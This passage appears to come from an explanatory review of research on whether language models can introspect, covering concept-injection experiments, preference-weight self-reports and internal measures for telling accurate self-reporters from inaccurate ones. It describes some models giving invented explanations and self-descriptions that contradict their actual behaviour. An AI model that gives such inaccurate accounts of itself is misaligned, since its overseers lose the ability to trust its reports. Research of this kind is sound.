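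An alteration might also make a model less confident in any answer it gives. If Qwen's confidence in an unrelated answer fell by the same amount, the drop wouldn't show that Qwen had detected a change to itself. The evidence from GLM is weaker. Ferrara chose the two areas because they were the largest of eight, didn't correct for that selection, and treats GLM's result as only suggestive. The area for how well GLM's confidence separated altered from sham runs was 0.571, with an interval that began at 0.503.

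Most of the models reported a change more often after a random alteration than after the intended one. Phi-4, for example, reported a change in 58% of runs with a random alteration and 30% of runs with the intended one. This resembles Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models react more readily to a disturbance than to its content.

Ferrara's results don't contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara's models were much smaller than those Lederman and Mahowald found able to detect alterations, and many of his alterations suppressed or rescaled part of the computation without adding a concept the model could name. Together, the studies suggest that this ability varies with the model, the alteration and the question asked.

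### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a model can report the causes of its choices, without planting a thought in it. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to choose for 100 fictional characters, each with five random weights like those for the washing machines. They worked out from its choices which weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the weights, which they had never trained it to do.

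| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between stated weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. At step 1,000, the model already made most of its choices as intended but could hardly describe how it made them. Accurate self-report came much later, so good performance on a task is poor evidence that a model can explain how it does the task. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up giving descriptions that tended to be the opposite of what they did, and Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain why.

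The difference seems to lie in where the model stores the preferences. When the researchers removed parts of the training layer by layer, the accurate version depended on layers 5 or 6 places earlier than the other version did. They suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use only information stored early enough. To test this, they retrained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that described itself poorly, and its self-reports became markedly more accurate.

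They then tried to recognize accurate self-reporters without reading their reports. They trained 32 pairs of models. Each pair had one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and the two made almost equally good choices. For each model, they estimated which of its trained parts mattered most for choosing and which mattered most for reporting. If the same preferences drive both, the two patterns should be similar. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones.

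This works better for groups than for single models. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.10, so if the scores followed bell curves, a tester who trusted every model above 0.2 would wrongly reject about 30% of the accurate reporters and accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones. Some of the rejected models might be right by luck or through another route, which Atkinson and colleagues call correct confabulation. They also point out that any internal measure has to be validated on cases with known answers. They knew the answers because they had chosen the preferences themselves, but nobody knows yet whether the measure works for more complicated states.

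### From planted states to ordinary ones

Planted states may not be representative of states that arise normally. Lindsey acknowledges that concept injection puts a model in a situation unlike anything in its training or normal use. A model might be able to detect unusual activity in general but still be unable to report a belief or an intention that arose in the usual way. This is a serious worry because the ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study hardly followed the states that developed during ordinary conversations.

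Another of Lindsey's experiments is a partial reply, because it tests something models do without being told to introspect. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's response and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But if he had planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's activity before the word appeared, Claude more often said the word was intended, sometimes with an invented explanation. Planting a different concept didn't have this effect, and neither did planting "bread" after the word. Claude therefore seems to check its earlier activity when judging whether a response was its own. *Interventional Training* gives some further support, as it found a moderate overlap between the parts of a model used to report planted signals and those used to report signals that arise on their own.

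Critics can also object that noticing a disturbance is much less than knowing one's own mind. Lederman and Mahowald reply that human introspection may work in a similar way. In an influential 1977 account, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their behaviour and make up a plausible explanation, as Rebouillat and colleagues' participants seem to have done after false cues. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some evidence that models also retain information about the content. After they stopped planting a concept, a model's stored activity still distinguished it from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the disturbance may have left the word more likely without the model recognizing it as a planted thought. Noticing that something is wrong could be enough to warn that an answer is unreliable, but it can't support a detailed description of a motive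 or a feeling.

Success with one kind of report also may not carry over to another. In Claude Opus 4.1, two of Lindsey's tests worked best at the same layer, which suggests a common mechanism, but the test with the unintended word worked best at an earlier layer. Lindsey concludes that models use several mechanisms for different purposes. In a summary of the work on mechanisms, Macar reports that after their initial training on text, models lack the ability these tests measure, and that they acquire it when developers train them to prefer some responses over others. Testers therefore have to check each kind of report separately, and again whenever the developer retrains the model.

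Testing a confidence report this way would mean changing the model's internal signal of uncertainty and checking whether the stated confidence changes with it. If it did, the report would be grounded in that signal, but the signal could still be wrong about whether the answer is correct.
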